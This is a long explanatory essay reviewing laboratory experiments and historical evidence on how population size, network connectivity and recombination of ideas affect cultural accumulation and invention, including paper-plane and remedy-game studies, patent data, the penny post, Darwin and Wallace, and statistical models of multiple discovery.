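Large populations differ from small ones in many ways, so comparing their toolkits can never fully isolate the effect of population size. Experimenters can avoid this problem by randomly assigning how many people each participant learns from. Their groups are tiny and their sessions short, but any difference between groups must come from their size or arrangement, or from chance.

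### Nets, knots and jigsaws

Maxime Derex and colleagues at the University of Montpellier published an early experiment of this kind in 2013. According to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*, 366 male students played 15 rounds of a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. They first watched videos showing how to draw an arrowhead and a fishing net. The net was harder to draw but earned more. After each round, players saw the others' scores and could watch step by step how one of them had done it.

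In larger groups, both tools deteriorated less and improved more often. Larger groups were also more likely to keep making both. The table shows how many groups had given up nets by the last round, meaning every member drew an arrowhead in that round. The last two columns show how many would have done so if each player had a fixed chance of choosing the arrowhead, regardless of group size.

| Players per group | Groups | Gave up nets | Expected at 73% per player | Expected at 80% per player |
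|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 8 | 8.0 | 9.6 |
| 4 | 12 | 5 | 3.4 | 4.9 |
| 8 | 12 | 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 12 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had done worse. Roughly, they argued that the pairs' results imply a 73 percent chance that any one player gives up nets. At that rate, fewer of the larger groups should have given up nets than did, as if each person in a large group were a poorer net maker. Derex (2014), in *Derex et al. reply*, objected that this method is unreliable because players who copy each other do not act independently. Data on individual players gave a figure of 80 percent, which fits the results well. Players in larger groups were also somewhat more likely to draw nets, though this difference could easily be due to chance.

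A change from 73 to 80 percent is enough to reverse the conclusion, so the experiment was too small to settle whether large groups made people better or worse at drawing nets. Derex adds that the theory requires only that a larger group be more likely to include somebody who can still do the difficult task. This is a fair reading of Henrich's model, but it makes the result less surprising. The same players stayed for all 15 rounds, so a group kept the net if one person continued to draw it.

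In Henrich's model, a skill has to survive being relearned by new people. Michael Muthukrishna, Henrich and colleagues came closer to this in an experiment published soon afterwards, in which newcomers replaced the previous participants for ten generations. Each newcomer could learn from either one or five people in the previous generation. In one task, untrained students had to reproduce a complicated picture with image-editing software and leave instructions for their successors. By the tenth generation, the least skilled student with five teachers did better than the most skilled student with one. In the other task, the first generation learned a set of climbing knots from an expert demonstration. Later generations lost some of the skill, but they lost less when they had five teachers. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* calls tasks like knot tying arguably closer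 to those of the human past than earlier laboratory tasks, such as building spaghetti towers.

The students knew how well each of their five possible teachers had done. In the picture task they tended to copy the best one, and in the knot task most chose to watch only one person. Having five teachers therefore helped mainly because the students could choose a good one, as Henrich's model assumes.

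Learners can also combine what several people know. Kempe and Mesoudi (2014), in *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, showed participants either one or three half-finished jigsaw puzzles from the previous generation. The number of pieces in place rose over the generations when participants saw three puzzles, but not when they saw one. Jigsaw solutions are easy to combine because a piece that one person has placed correctly is still correct alongside pieces placed by others.

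### Paper planes that stopped improving

An experiment with paper planes gave the opposite result. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019) asked 543 Australian students to fold a sheet of paper into a plane that would fly as far as possible. Each student had five minutes to fold the plane and threw it three times from a chair. From the second generation on, students first studied one, two or four planes from the previous generation, each labelled with its best distance. They had 90 seconds with each plane, then folded their own from memory. A separate set of students worked alone, each folding eight planes in turn and studying their previous plane before folding the next.

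| Planes studied | Students | Chains | Change in distance, first to eighth generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own previous plane | 31 | 31 | +1.38 m |
| One | 128 | 16 | +1.21 m |
| Two | 128 | 8 | +0.22 m |
| Four | 256 | 8 | −0.23 m |

The larger groups had more varied planes to learn from, and their best first-generation plane flew farther than the best in smaller groups. An earlier paper-plane experiment by Caldwell and Millen had also found no benefit from having more people to copy, but it gave everyone the same total viewing time, so people in larger groups had less time for each plane. Fay and colleagues removed this disadvantage, but the larger groups still did not improve.

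The researchers suspect that the students ran out of working memory, which holds about four items. A plane, its distance and the way to fold it make three. To test this, they rated photographs of planes for similarity and found that students copied less closely when they had more planes to study. But the 1,449 ratings compare each plane with every plane its maker had seen. A student who copied the best of four planes perfectly would still get low ratings against the other three, so average similarity would fall even if nobody forgot anything. Students also favoured the farther-flying planes about as strongly in large groups as in small ones, which would be unexpected if they had lost track of which plane was which.

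Combining designs may have caused some of the larger groups' trouble. Their planes had more folds, and Fay and colleagues mention that students may have mixed features from several designs. The parts of a plane depend on one another, like those of the Inuit bow, so the nose of one good plane and the wings of another may make a bad plane. This would explain why having three models helped with a jigsaw but having four did not help with a plane.

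In a published letter, J. P. Martens objected that people normally choose whom to learn from, for instance by following someone with prestige, so they never have to study every poor design. In *Reply to Martens*, Fay, De Kleine and colleagues called this plausible but said they had deliberately excluded such choices to isolate the effect of group size. They pointed out that more variety had also exposed students to worse planes. Larger groups may need to filter out bad examples before these use up people's attention. People can do this by choosing a teacher, and meeting others one at a time or writing things down might also work.

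The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Henrich's model depends on learners choosing whom to copy, and the plane experiment removed that choice. Real apprentices probably fall between these two cases. They have years to watch and may know who brings home the most meat, though luck affects any one hunt. A student with 90 seconds for each of four planes finds it much harder to tell good advice from bad.

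### Why full sharing can leave a group stuck

Muthukrishna and Henrich expect "larger and more interconnected populations" to accumulate culture faster, though they later warned that a population can be too connected. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) had already kept group size fixed and found that more connection could reduce cultural accumulation.

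In one experiment, 144 students in groups of six tried to develop a remedy for a virtual virus. Players started with six ingredients, mixed three at a time, and had 72 attempts. In the 12 fully connected groups, everyone saw everyone else's recipes and scores after each attempt. In the other 12, players worked in pairs and saw only their partner's results for the first 36 attempts. After that, one player at a time visited another pair for three attempts and then returned, until all six had made one visit.

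The scoring explains what happened next. The ingredients belonged to two hidden types, each with members worth 6, 8 and 10 points. A recipe's score was

(1 + 0.5a) × (sum of the three values) / b

where a is 0, 1 or 2 for recipes with one, two or three different ingredients, and b is 1 if they all belong to one type and 2 if the types are mixed. All three ingredients of one type therefore scored 2 × 24 = 48. Replacing the 6 with the other type's 10 gave 2 × 28 / 2 = 28, although the ingredients were worth more. There were two 48-point recipes, one for each type, and each unlocked a new ingredient, which Derex and Boyd call A1 and B1. A1 led on to A2 and A3, and B1 to B2 and B3. To get any further, a group needed both A3 and B3.

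Suppose one player in a fully connected group discovers A1. The other five see the higher score, and in the experiment players adopted a useful new ingredient within two attempts almost 70 percent of the time. Recipes containing A1 earn a bonus of 90 percent of the best earlier score, about 43 points, added to their ordinary score, so even a poor one usually beats the earlier best of 48. Players are paid for their total score, and anyone who goes back to look for B1 must try recipes that earn less than the group's current ones. The group improves its A recipes as far as A3 but can't advance further because nobody has B3.

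Players in pairs were just as keen to copy success, but a discovery could spread only to one partner. Some pairs took the A path while others took the B path. When visitors began to arrive, players could bring one pair's A3 together with another's B3.

Ten of the 12 fully connected groups reached the third level on one path, and none reached it on both. They found their best recipe after 35 attempts on average and made no progress in the second half of the game. Seven of the 12 partly connected groups reached the third level on both paths (A3 and B3), and all seven combined them. Of the five that failed, three had all their pairs on the same path. Chance would produce about three such groups in 12, since three pairs that each pick one of two paths at random will all agree a quarter of the time. In the other two groups, the pairs started on different paths, but the visits came too early, and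 the less successful pairs saw a better recipe and abandoned their own path before finishing it.

The partly connected groups scored lower at first. A group that had to stop after 30 attempts would have done better by sharing everything, so the best arrangement depends on how long people can wait.

### When more connection helps

Derex and Boyd's game was designed to favor groups that explored separate paths, because its best recipes required ingredients from both. An earlier experiment by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts, in which players searched a map for the most valuable spot, found that better-connected groups did better. Players could jump to any point on the map, so a group on a low peak could reach a higher one with a single lucky guess. Derex and Boyd argue that technology is different, because most inventions can't be made until somebody has made the earlier ones they depend on.

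Their game also made learning effortless, since anyone who saw a recipe could use it at once. Isolation keeps real groups different but may also make them lose skills, as Henrich argued for Tasmania, so an intermediate amount of contact should be best. Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018) reached this conclusion in *Divide and conquer*, using a mathematical model of fragmented populations. In a later model, presented in *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture*, adding links always raised the highest level of development but reduced the number of different things people invented, and the average person's payoff was highest at an intermediate number of links. The best network therefore depends on which outcome one wants. *Innovation-facilitating networks create inequality* (2023) used simulated players in a similar game and found that the networks that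 helped the group invent also left its members less equal.

The Montpellier students were also handicapped by not being allowed to talk. Six people around a table could agree that three of them would keep working on B. *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) examines this difference in a model where people can copy a better solution or work together on a new one. Sparse networks did better when people mostly copied, and dense networks did better when they mostly collaborated. Groups in a dense network could get both advantages if they collaborated first and copied later. Full connection may therefore do harm mainly when people can share only a finished answer and its score.

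What people share may matter more than how many links they have. In *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation*, Colas, Perez and colleagues (2026) simulated ten players who combined elements such as water and fire to make new ones, using a model fitted to how people play the game. They compared standard arrangements, including fixed pairs and random networks, with programs that selected what to pass on based on what each player already knew. The best program produced 37 percent more discoveries than the best standard arrangement. This advantage disappeared when the researchers kept the program's links and timing but passed on items at random. This suggests that partial isolation is a crude way of making sure that people know different things. *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that groups of language models also did best with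 partial, changing connections.

Larger experiments with people have had similarly mixed results. In *Effects of network connectivity and functional diversity distribution on human collective ideation*, Cao, Dong and colleagues (2025) had 617 university students write slogans and stories on an online network. Students in clustered networks where neighbours had similar backgrounds explored a wider range of ideas, but groups with backgrounds scattered at random produced the most useful ones. *The benefits of network centralization for collective intelligence* describes an experiment with 1,620 people on networks with a central core. It attributes the benefit of centralization to the core stopping people at the edges from influencing one another directly, which protects exploration much as separate pairs do.

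Nearly all these experiments share results automatically, but outside the laboratory people may keep a good method to themselves. Guido, Derex and Romaniuc (2024), in *Network Connectivity and Repeated Interactions in an Information Sharing Dilemma*, paid participants to play a game in which they could lose their advantage by sharing valuable information, and found that meeting the same people repeatedly had a limited effect on sharing. A map of who knows whom may therefore overstate how far know-how spreads.

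### Forager camps as partly connected groups

People visit and move between forager camps, so the camps resemble the partly connected arrangement on a larger scale. In 2020 Andrea Migliano and colleagues used wearable sensors to record contacts within and between camps of the Agta, foragers in the Philippines. They then simulated a version of the remedy game on these networks, and the simulated Agta reached the combined recipes faster than a fully connected population of the same size. *The origins of human cumulative culture* goes further and attributes the origin of *Homo sapiens* to innovations that arose in separate but connected populations and then came together.

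Derex and Boyd are more cautious about camps. They argue that bands speaking the same language probably meet too often to develop very different technologies, and that the effect is more likely when different peoples meet. They reason that separation matters only if inventions spread between groups more slowly than groups produce them. In the remedy game, a pair could make several discoveries before its first visitor arrived. If a forager camp makes an important improvement once in a few generations and a visitor can carry it to the next valley within a year, every camp will have it long before anyone invents an alternative. The Agta simulation used real contacts but took its speed of invention from the game.

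Derex and Boyd suggest that growing contact between distinct peoples could help explain the burst of new tools in the Upper Palaeolithic, when raw materials began to travel long distances and people made more use of beads and other ornaments. They also predict that, of two populations of the same size, the one with more markers of group identity should have more complex technology, because such markers suggest that it contained distinct groups. Archaeologists could test this, but they already count beads among the signs of complex culture, so they would have to compare ornaments with a separate measure, such as the number of parts in hunting weapons.

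### An afternoon and a millennium

The largest group in the 2013 experiment had 16 people, but the theory concerns thousands. Henrich's formula allows a comparison, because multiplying the number of learners by eight adds the same amount to average skill whether a group grows from 2 to 16 or from 1,000 to 8,000. But this assumes that people in a large population can still recognise the best method, and the paper-plane students had trouble doing so with four options. *A cultural evolutionary theory that explains both gradual and punctuated change* also questions the assumption, because a dense population produces many more near-identical options, and learners may be unable to keep up.

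In *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024) had 570 American students invent tools for carving virtual totem poles. As in earlier experiments, scores rose from one generation to the next in chains of four people, and groups of four did better than groups of two. Some students worked alone in four separate 25-minute sessions, so each had as much time as a whole chain. These students clearly outperformed both the chains and the groups of four.

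The returning students did better largely because they had practised. At the start of each session, everyone had to rebuild the tools already discovered, using saved recipes. By the fourth session, a returning student needed 3.2 minutes for this, while the fourth person in a chain needed 8.7 minutes despite having fewer tools to rebuild. Groups wasted effort because members worked on the same problems at the same time. In groups of two, about 45 percent of the combinations a person tried were new to the group, compared with 34 percent in groups of four.

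Over 100 minutes, one experienced person seems to be worth more than four novices, and a critic of the collective brain could cite this result. But outside the laboratory, a person has only one lifetime in which to gain experience. Derex and colleagues doubt that any experiment can test whether culture exceeds what one person could invent in a lifetime, since no session lasts that long. Like the castaways, the students who worked alone also brought a great deal of inherited know-how.

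In the totem pole experiment, the second person in a chain spent about 20 percent of the session rebuilding what others had found, and the fourth spent 35 percent. If this share kept growing over centuries, a generation would eventually spend all its time catching up and have none left for inventing. Longer childhoods, better teaching and specialised crafts can postpone that point, but a 25-minute session is too short for any of them.

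## Patents, recombined ideas and discoveries made more than once

The laboratory games lasted an afternoon, whereas patents and scientific papers record centuries of real invention. Muthukrishna and Henrich argue from this history that an invention seldom depends on the person who gets the credit, because someone else would eventually have had the same lucky accident, combined the same ideas or made the same small improvement. If they are right, new ideas must consist mostly of existing ones, and many people must be able to combine them.

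### Accidents and improvements

The engineer Percy Spencer discovered the principle behind the microwave oven when radar equipment melted a chocolate bar in his pocket. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin after a mould drifted in through a window and killed some bacteria. Muthukrishna and Henrich also list Teflon, Velcro, X-rays and safety glass as accidents. Each inventor also had to recognise what had happened, as Goodyear did with the rubber on the stove. The list cannot show how common such accidents are.

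At least 22 people made incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan, and Gutenberg mainly popularised existing printing techniques. Researchers who drew up family trees of bicycles and portable radios found that components had moved between designs. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* concludes that large leaps are "rarely a product of causal cogitation" and typically come from luck and recombination.

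The light bulb is a weaker example of repeated invention than it looks. Bulbs that burn out within minutes and bulbs that last a household for weeks are both incandescent, but only the second kind can replace a gas lamp. The count of 22 earlier inventors shows that the general idea was common, but not that 22 people could have made the commercial version.

In Muthukrishna and Henrich's account, the pace of invention depends on contact, accurate copying and variety, which correspond to N, α and β in Henrich's model of Tasmania. As evidence for variety, they cite a comparison of 68 countries in which those with a wider spread of values and beliefs were more innovative, though wealth or political freedom might encourage both. *Not by transmission alone* argues that research on cultural evolution has studied how ideas spread far more than where they come from. This criticism applies to Henrich's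 model, in which new variants simply appear as lucky copies.

### How fast combinations multiply

Ten components can form 45 different pairs. Each of the ten can join any of the other nine, which gives 90, but this counts every pair twice. In general, n components form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 20 components form 190. Larger combinations multiply faster still:

| Components | Pairs | Sets of three | Sets of any size |
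|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 | about 1,000 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | about 1 million |
| 40 | 780 | 9,880 | about 1.1 trillion |

A society with twice as many ideas has about four times as many pairs to try, and every successful combination becomes a component for later ones. Writers on the collective brain therefore expect invention to accelerate as populations grow and make contact.

The economist Martin Weitzman saw that, by the same arithmetic, growth soon comes to depend on how many combinations people can test and turn into something usable. His *Recombinant Growth* (1998) modelled research on a plant-breeding station that crosses existing varieties to produce new ones. Suppose a society can test 50 pairs a year. With ten components, it runs out of pairs within a year and has to wait for new components. With 40, it has almost 16 years of testing ahead, and each success adds more pairs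 to test. Weitzman's own example, as *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* recounts, was Edison's search for a filament. Edison already had the rest of the bulb and tried it with thousands of materials.

Most combinations are also useless. When the economist Paul Romer presented such calculations at a seminar, George Akerlof reportedly asked whether most of them weren't "like chicken ice cream". Charles Jones tells this story in *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022), which calculates how much the enormous number of combinations helps. If the quality of recipes follows an exponential distribution, in which very good ones are very rare, the best of K recipes improves only with the logarithm of K. Going from 10 ingredients to 20 raises the number of possible recipes from about a thousand to about a million, but the best of the million is only about twice as good as the best of the thousand. Henrich's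 formula contains a logarithm because it also concerns the best result among many attempts.

In the combinatorial model, steady economic growth needs a rapidly rising flow of useful ideas, each a modest improvement. In a rival model by Samuel Kortum, occasional ideas are very large improvements, so a constant flow is enough. Jones points out that the annual numbers of patents, breakthrough patents and academic papers have all risen substantially. This favours the combinatorial model, although the number of patents also depends on patent law and on how eagerly companies file.

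Weitzman's limit implies that once there are more combinations of ideas than anyone can try, additional people help mainly by testing them, and additional ideas do little by themselves. Recombination is also compatible with the view that a few people invent far more than others, because some people may be better at choosing what to test. If one combination in 10,000 works, someone who can recognize 99 in 100 as hopeless without testing them needs to test about 100, while someone choosing at random needs to test about 10,000.

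### Two centuries of American patents

In *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (2014), Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues used United States patents from 1790 to 2010 to test how far invention consists of recombination. Patent examiners label each invention with codes for the technologies that make it new. There are about 161,000 codes, including one for testing the properties of materials with superconductors that work above 30 kelvin. If a patent carries codes A and B, and an earlier patent carried the same two, it refines an existing combination. If A and C have both appeared before but never together, the first patent to carry both is a new combination of old technologies.

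Seventy-seven percent of the patents carried at least two codes. In the nineteenth century nearly half had only one, but by 2010 that share had fallen to about 12 percent. New codes appeared about as fast as new patents until around 1870 and then became much rarer, but throughout the period about 60 percent of new patents introduced a combination of codes that no earlier patent had used. Inventors show no sign of running out of combinations, since 161,000 codes allow about 13 billion pairs.

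This is good evidence that patented inventions usually draw on several technologies. The slowdown in new codes is harder to interpret. When the Patent Office creates a code, it also adds it to older patents that fit, so a technology can appear to date from long before anyone thought of it as separate. By the researchers' count, about 150,000 codes were in use by the late nineteenth century, which would leave only about 11,000 for everything first developed since, including radio, computing and genetic engineering. The codes probably describe broad functions, such as heating or switching, better than they describe new abilities. An examiner may also need three codes to describe an invention that its inventor never thought of as a combination.

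Whether the share stays constant at 60 percent depends on how it is counted. Jones cites a study by Ufuk Akcigit, William Kerr and Tom Nicholas in which the share of American patents based on a new combination rose from half in the nineteenth century to more than three-quarters in recent decades. They also found that inventors still use more than 80 percent of the technologies ever developed. Both studies find that recombination is common, but only Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas find that it has become more common.

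Important inventions may also arise differently from common ones. *The Double-Edged Sword of Recombination in Breakthrough Innovation* used the wording of patents on carbon nanotubes and related molecules to identify those that opened a new topic. These tended to come from inventors working within a narrow area, while patents that combined more distant knowledge tended to be worth more. Someone who knows a field thoroughly can notice an odd result that a newcomer with ideas from elsewhere might miss. The study covers one technical field, so it shows only that recombining distant ideas is not the sole source of breakthroughs.

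### More knowledge than one inventor can hold

As inventions combine more technologies, fewer people know all the parts. The machines that print circuits on advanced computer chips weigh 180 tons and, according to the economist Benjamin Jones, use inputs from 5,000 suppliers. Jones found in 2009 that American inventors had become older at their first patent, worked in larger teams and changed fields less often. One would expect these changes if each generation has more to learn before it can add anything, as the students in the totem pole experiment did.

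Specialisation makes links between people more valuable. Suppose an invention requires three specialities, and one researcher in a hundred knows each. If people learn them independently, only one in a million knows all three, but a team of three can cover them. Specialisation can also make some inventors hard to replace. A team can usually find another expert in a common speciality, but it may have no substitute for the only person who knows two distant ones.

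### Cheap letters and early e-mail

One way to test whether links between people raise invention is to compare cities of different sizes. Muthukrishna and Henrich cite evidence that larger cities produce more patents per person. But ambitious inventors move to cities, which may explain the difference even if city life doesn't make people more inventive. A better test would change how easily people can communicate while leaving them where they are.

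Until 10 January 1840, the price of a letter in Britain depended on the distance it travelled and the number of sheets. A three-sheet letter from London to Edinburgh cost 39½ pence, or between 10 and 20 percent of a professor's daily wage. The Uniform Penny Post then replaced these charges with one low rate for the whole country, which cut the price of the same letter to 2 pence. The number of letters rose from 73 million to 151 million within a year, and reached 312 million by 1850.

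In *A Penny for Your Thoughts*, Hanlon, Heblich and colleagues (2022) studied how the 1840 postal reform affected science and invention. They traced the scientists named in 389 articles that British authors published between 1830 and 1849 in the *Philosophical Transactions*, the country's leading scientific journal. Scientists who lived far apart had paid the highest postage, so the reform should have helped them most. Before 1840, authors cited distant colleagues less than nearby ones. Part of this gap was due to the cost of communicating over distance, and the researchers estimate that the reform removed about 70 percent of that part.

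This design excludes many alternative explanations. Hanlon and colleagues tested whether citations rose more between the pairs of places whose postage fell most, after allowing for lasting ties between any two places and for changes in how much the scientists in each place cited others and were cited. The main difficulty is that railways spread in the same years and also brought distant people together, so the researchers calculated travel costs by road, rail and water for each year. The old postal charges helped because they rose with distance in steps, so two pairs of towns nearly the same distance apart could have quite different savings.

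They then examined 7,172 patents from England and Wales. Towns where access to other places by letter improved most later produced more patents, even after the researchers allowed for travel costs, population and differing trends between counties. The evidence that cheaper post caused the extra patents is fairly strong, but it also helped inventors write to patent agents, backers and customers, so the spread of ideas may not explain the whole increase.

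Acemoglu, Moscona and Robinson (2016), in *State Capacity and American Technology*, found a similar pattern in the United States between 1837 and 1899. In a county with no earlier patents, the opening of the first post office was followed by an average of 0.18 more patents in the long run. The figure fell to 0.05 when they controlled for literacy, slavery, farming and manufacturing. Patenting did not predict later post offices, which makes it unlikely that inventors attracted them. But courts and land offices had often arrived too, and inventors could mail their patent applications for free. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established causation beyond doubt.

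A third study, *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation* (Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger, 2022), followed American universities as they joined BITNET, an early e-mail network, at different times in the 1980s. It found that inventors connected with a university patented substantially more after it joined, mainly in teams that had not worked together before. The increase in new teams would be expected if e-mail itself was responsible, though universities keen on new technology might have joined early and patented more anyway. It also suggests that links help by letting people work together, as well as by giving them more to copy. None of these studies tests whether people can be too connected, as they were in the remedy game, because scientists who could send a letter for a penny were still only loosely in touch with the rest of the country.

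### Darwin and Wallace

If inventions come from ideas that many people share, several people should sometimes make the same one. The best-known case is the theory of evolution by natural selection. Charles Darwin arrived at it in 1838 after reading Thomas Malthus's essay on population, which argues that people multiply faster than their food. Darwin wrote a sketch in 1842 and a long essay in 1844 but published neither. In February 1858 Alfred Russel Wallace, who was collecting animals in what is now Indonesia, remembered Malthus's essay during a bout of fever and had much the same idea, which he wrote up and posted to Darwin. Darwin's friends arranged a reading of both men's work in London on 1 July 1858, and Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* the following year.

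Muthukrishna and Henrich explain the coincidence by what Darwin and Wallace had in common. Both had read Malthus and Robert Chambers's *Vestiges of the Natural History of Creation*, and both had travelled widely among islands, where neighbouring species differ in revealing ways. The part about Malthus is convincing, since both men credited his essay. *Vestiges* cannot have given Darwin the idea, because it came out in October 1844, two years after his sketch. It persuaded Wallace that species change, so it may well have helped him.

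Darwin and Wallace were not wholly independent either. Wallace had read Darwin's account of the *Beagle* voyage before he became a traveller, and without Darwin he might have had a different career. The two had also exchanged letters about species before 1858, though Darwin had not explained natural selection in them.

Still, Wallace's essay suggests that natural selection would have appeared in print by about 1858 even if Darwin had never thought of it. Publication alone, however, did not persuade biologists. The joint reading of Darwin's and Wallace's papers attracted so little notice that the president of the Linnean Society remarked that the year had produced no striking discoveries. Patrick Matthew had published the principle in 1831, in an appendix to a book on timber for warships, and almost nobody noticed. Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* changed biologists' minds with twenty years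 of evidence, and there is no sign that anyone else was about to write such a book.

### What chance alone would produce

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Four people observed sunspots in 1611, for example, and several built steamboats. Ogburn and Thomas reasoned that every large population contains people of great ability, so what varies between periods is the stock of existing knowledge. On this view, once there were boats and steam engines, somebody was going to put them together, and the invention didn't depend on any particular person.

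The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961, after studying 264 such cases. He argued that discoveries with a single discoverer are the ones that need explaining, because scientists often drop a project when they see that somebody else has published it, and the discovery may then look as if only one person was working on it.

But multiple discoveries also arise by chance. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price compared discoveries to apples on a tree. Suppose that 1,000 blindfolded people each reach for one of 1,000 apples at random. Some apples attract several hands and others none, although the average is one hand per apple. The Poisson distribution describes this. If people make each possible discovery μ times on average, the share made exactly k times is

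e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1. These are the percentages for different averages:

| Average (μ) | Never made | Made once | Made more than once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61 | 30 | 9 |
| 1 | 37 | 37 | 26 |
| 2 | 14 | 27 | 59 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 96 |

If possible discoveries have an average of one discoverer each, more than a quarter have more than one, but people miss more than a third. Of the discoveries people do make, 58 percent have a single discoverer and would have been missed without that person. A long list of discoveries made more than once therefore doesn't prove that discoveries are inevitable. If they were, the average would have to be much higher, and single discoverers would be rare.

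Merton's cases allow a rough check, because with an average of one, 1,000 possible discoveries would happen to produce 264 multiples:

| Number of discoverers | Merton's cases | Expected if μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 or more | 11 | 0.6 |

Price noted that the fit is good for two, three and four discoverers. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton later expanded the argument using 579 multiples, 449 of which had only two discoverers. That implies an average of somewhat less than one discoverer per potential discovery.

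The last row of the table fits badly. Eleven discoveries had six or more discoverers, when chance would give fewer than one such discovery. This is probably because a single average doesn't suit all discoveries. Some are so close to common knowledge that many people make them, while others average far less than one discoverer. Historians may also search harder for rival claimants to a famous discovery, which would inflate the same row.

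The Poisson model takes the average number of times a discovery is made as given, so it does not settle whether discoveries depend on chance or on the times. That average depends on how many people are able to make the discovery, which the collective brain theory tries to explain. Cheaper postage or a larger population should raise the average for every discovery within reach. Price's and Simonton's argument rules out inevitability, but Muthukrishna and Henrich can still say that a better-connected society misses fewer discoveries.

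### When are two discoveries the same?

All these counts depend on what qualifies as the same discovery. Most lists include oxygen and credit it to Carl Wilhelm Scheele, Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier. Scheele and Priestley each prepared the gas, but both explained it with the theory of phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off. Lavoisier heard about the gas from Priestley in 1774 and later recognised it as an element that burning things take up. His discovery therefore depended on Priestley's, but it was a different one because it replaced the phlogiston theory. Thomas Kuhn came to a similar conclusion in 1959 about the conservation of energy, which historians credit to as many as a dozen people. Their early papers shared only fragments, and only later readers, who knew how the fragments fitted together, saw them as one discovery.

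The more broadly discoveries are described, the more of them count as multiples. Muthukrishna and Henrich give an example from their own field. Two of the first experiments on group size, the game with arrowheads and fishing nets and the study of image editing and knots, appeared online on the same day. They count as a multiple discovery if the finding is described as "larger groups of learners keep skills better". But one experiment kept the same players throughout and the other replaced them every generation, which considerably affects what can be concluded from each.

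Repeated discoveries can be defined strictly in structural biology, where researchers deposit protein structures in a public database and two teams sometimes work out the same one. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein, in a study published in 2025, found that the teams that came second received about 20 percent fewer citations than the winners. There is little doubt in these races that both teams found the same thing and that one team would have been enough. But researchers already knew the protein existed and wanted its structure, so these cases are weak evidence about ideas nobody was looking for.

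Researchers can now search large collections of papers for simultaneous discoveries without starting from famous names. The usual measure of whether a paper changed the direction of its field, the CD index, measures how often later papers cite it without citing the work it built on. It fails for simultaneous discoveries because, if one of the two teams cites the other, the index can rank one paper near the top and the other near the bottom (University of Virginia, *A New Measure of Scientific Disruption*). In *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2026) instead give each paper two positions on a kind of map, one based on the work that led to it and the other on the work that followed. A paper is disruptive if its two positions are far apart, and two papers may be simultaneous discoveries if the same later work followed from both.

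In physics the method produced 18,417 candidate pairs. In the 2025 version of the work, Kim and colleagues checked 80 highly cited papers by hand. Thirty-four were independent simultaneous discoveries, and in another 30 the same authors had split one discovery between papers. So fewer than half of even the prominent candidates were multiples in Merton's sense. The method does find genuine multiples that citation counts hide, but the number of pairs is not a reliable estimate of how many multiples there are.

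Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, treat such results as evidence that simultaneous discoveries can be predicted from a field's publications, because people who explore similar ideas make the same discoveries. This would strongly support Ogburn and Thomas. However, the physics study identified simultaneous discoveries partly through the papers that later cited them, and recognising such discoveries afterwards is much easier than predicting one that two teams will make next year.

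### How long the world would have waited

Even if somebody else would have made a discovery, it matters whether they would have taken a month or a century. The frequency of multiples gives a rough idea. Suppose that people make a discovery at a steady average rate once it becomes possible, and that news of it takes T years to reach everyone else who might make it. If a share m of discoveries have a second discoverer within that time, the average wait without the first discoverer is

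T / −ln(1 − m)

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. If news takes a year to spread and half of all discoveries are multiples, the wait is about a year and a half. If a tenth are multiples, it is about nine and a half years, and if one in a hundred is, about a century.

Nobody has a good value for m, because Ogburn, Merton and Simonton collected multiples rather than taking a random sample of discoveries. The steady rate is also a simplification, since knowledge usually grows during the delay, which brings the discovery within reach of more people and shortens the delay. But an average delay of ten years could also combine many discoveries that would have taken months with a few that would have taken generations, and those few are the ones believers in genius have in mind.

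### When a leading scientist dies

Merton thought multiple discovery was compatible with genius. He and Elinor Barber examined some 400 of the physicist Lord Kelvin's papers and found 32 discoveries that 30 other scientists, between them, had also made. On this view, other people could make any one of a great scientist's discoveries, but it would take many of them to make them all. Without Kelvin, others in his field would have made the same discoveries later, or made them on time and neglected something else.

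Unexpected deaths show what happens when an important collaborator is lost. A 2010 study by Pierre Azoulay and colleagues examined 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly and prematurely. Their collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 percent on average and did not recover. In a later study of American inventors, Xavier Jaravel and colleagues found that eight years after an inventor died young, that person's former co-inventors were producing 15 percent fewer patents, weighted by citations. These lasting declines suggest that people are not interchangeable, since the survivors should otherwise have soon found equally good collaborators.

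The death of a leading scientist can bring new researchers into a field. In 2019 Azoulay and colleagues compared the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died prematurely with similar fields whose leading scientist was still alive. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the field, but people who had never worked with the scientist published about 8 percent more. These newcomers drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. They seem to have stayed away while the leading scientist and close associates dominated the field.

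These findings show that individuals make a difference, since one person's presence affected both what close colleagues achieved and which ideas the field pursued. But they do not show that progress depended on the person who died, because the fields carried on. Newcomers might have done some of their best work sooner if the leading scientist had not been in the way. The fully connected groups were limited in much the same way, since they improved one remedy and never found the other.

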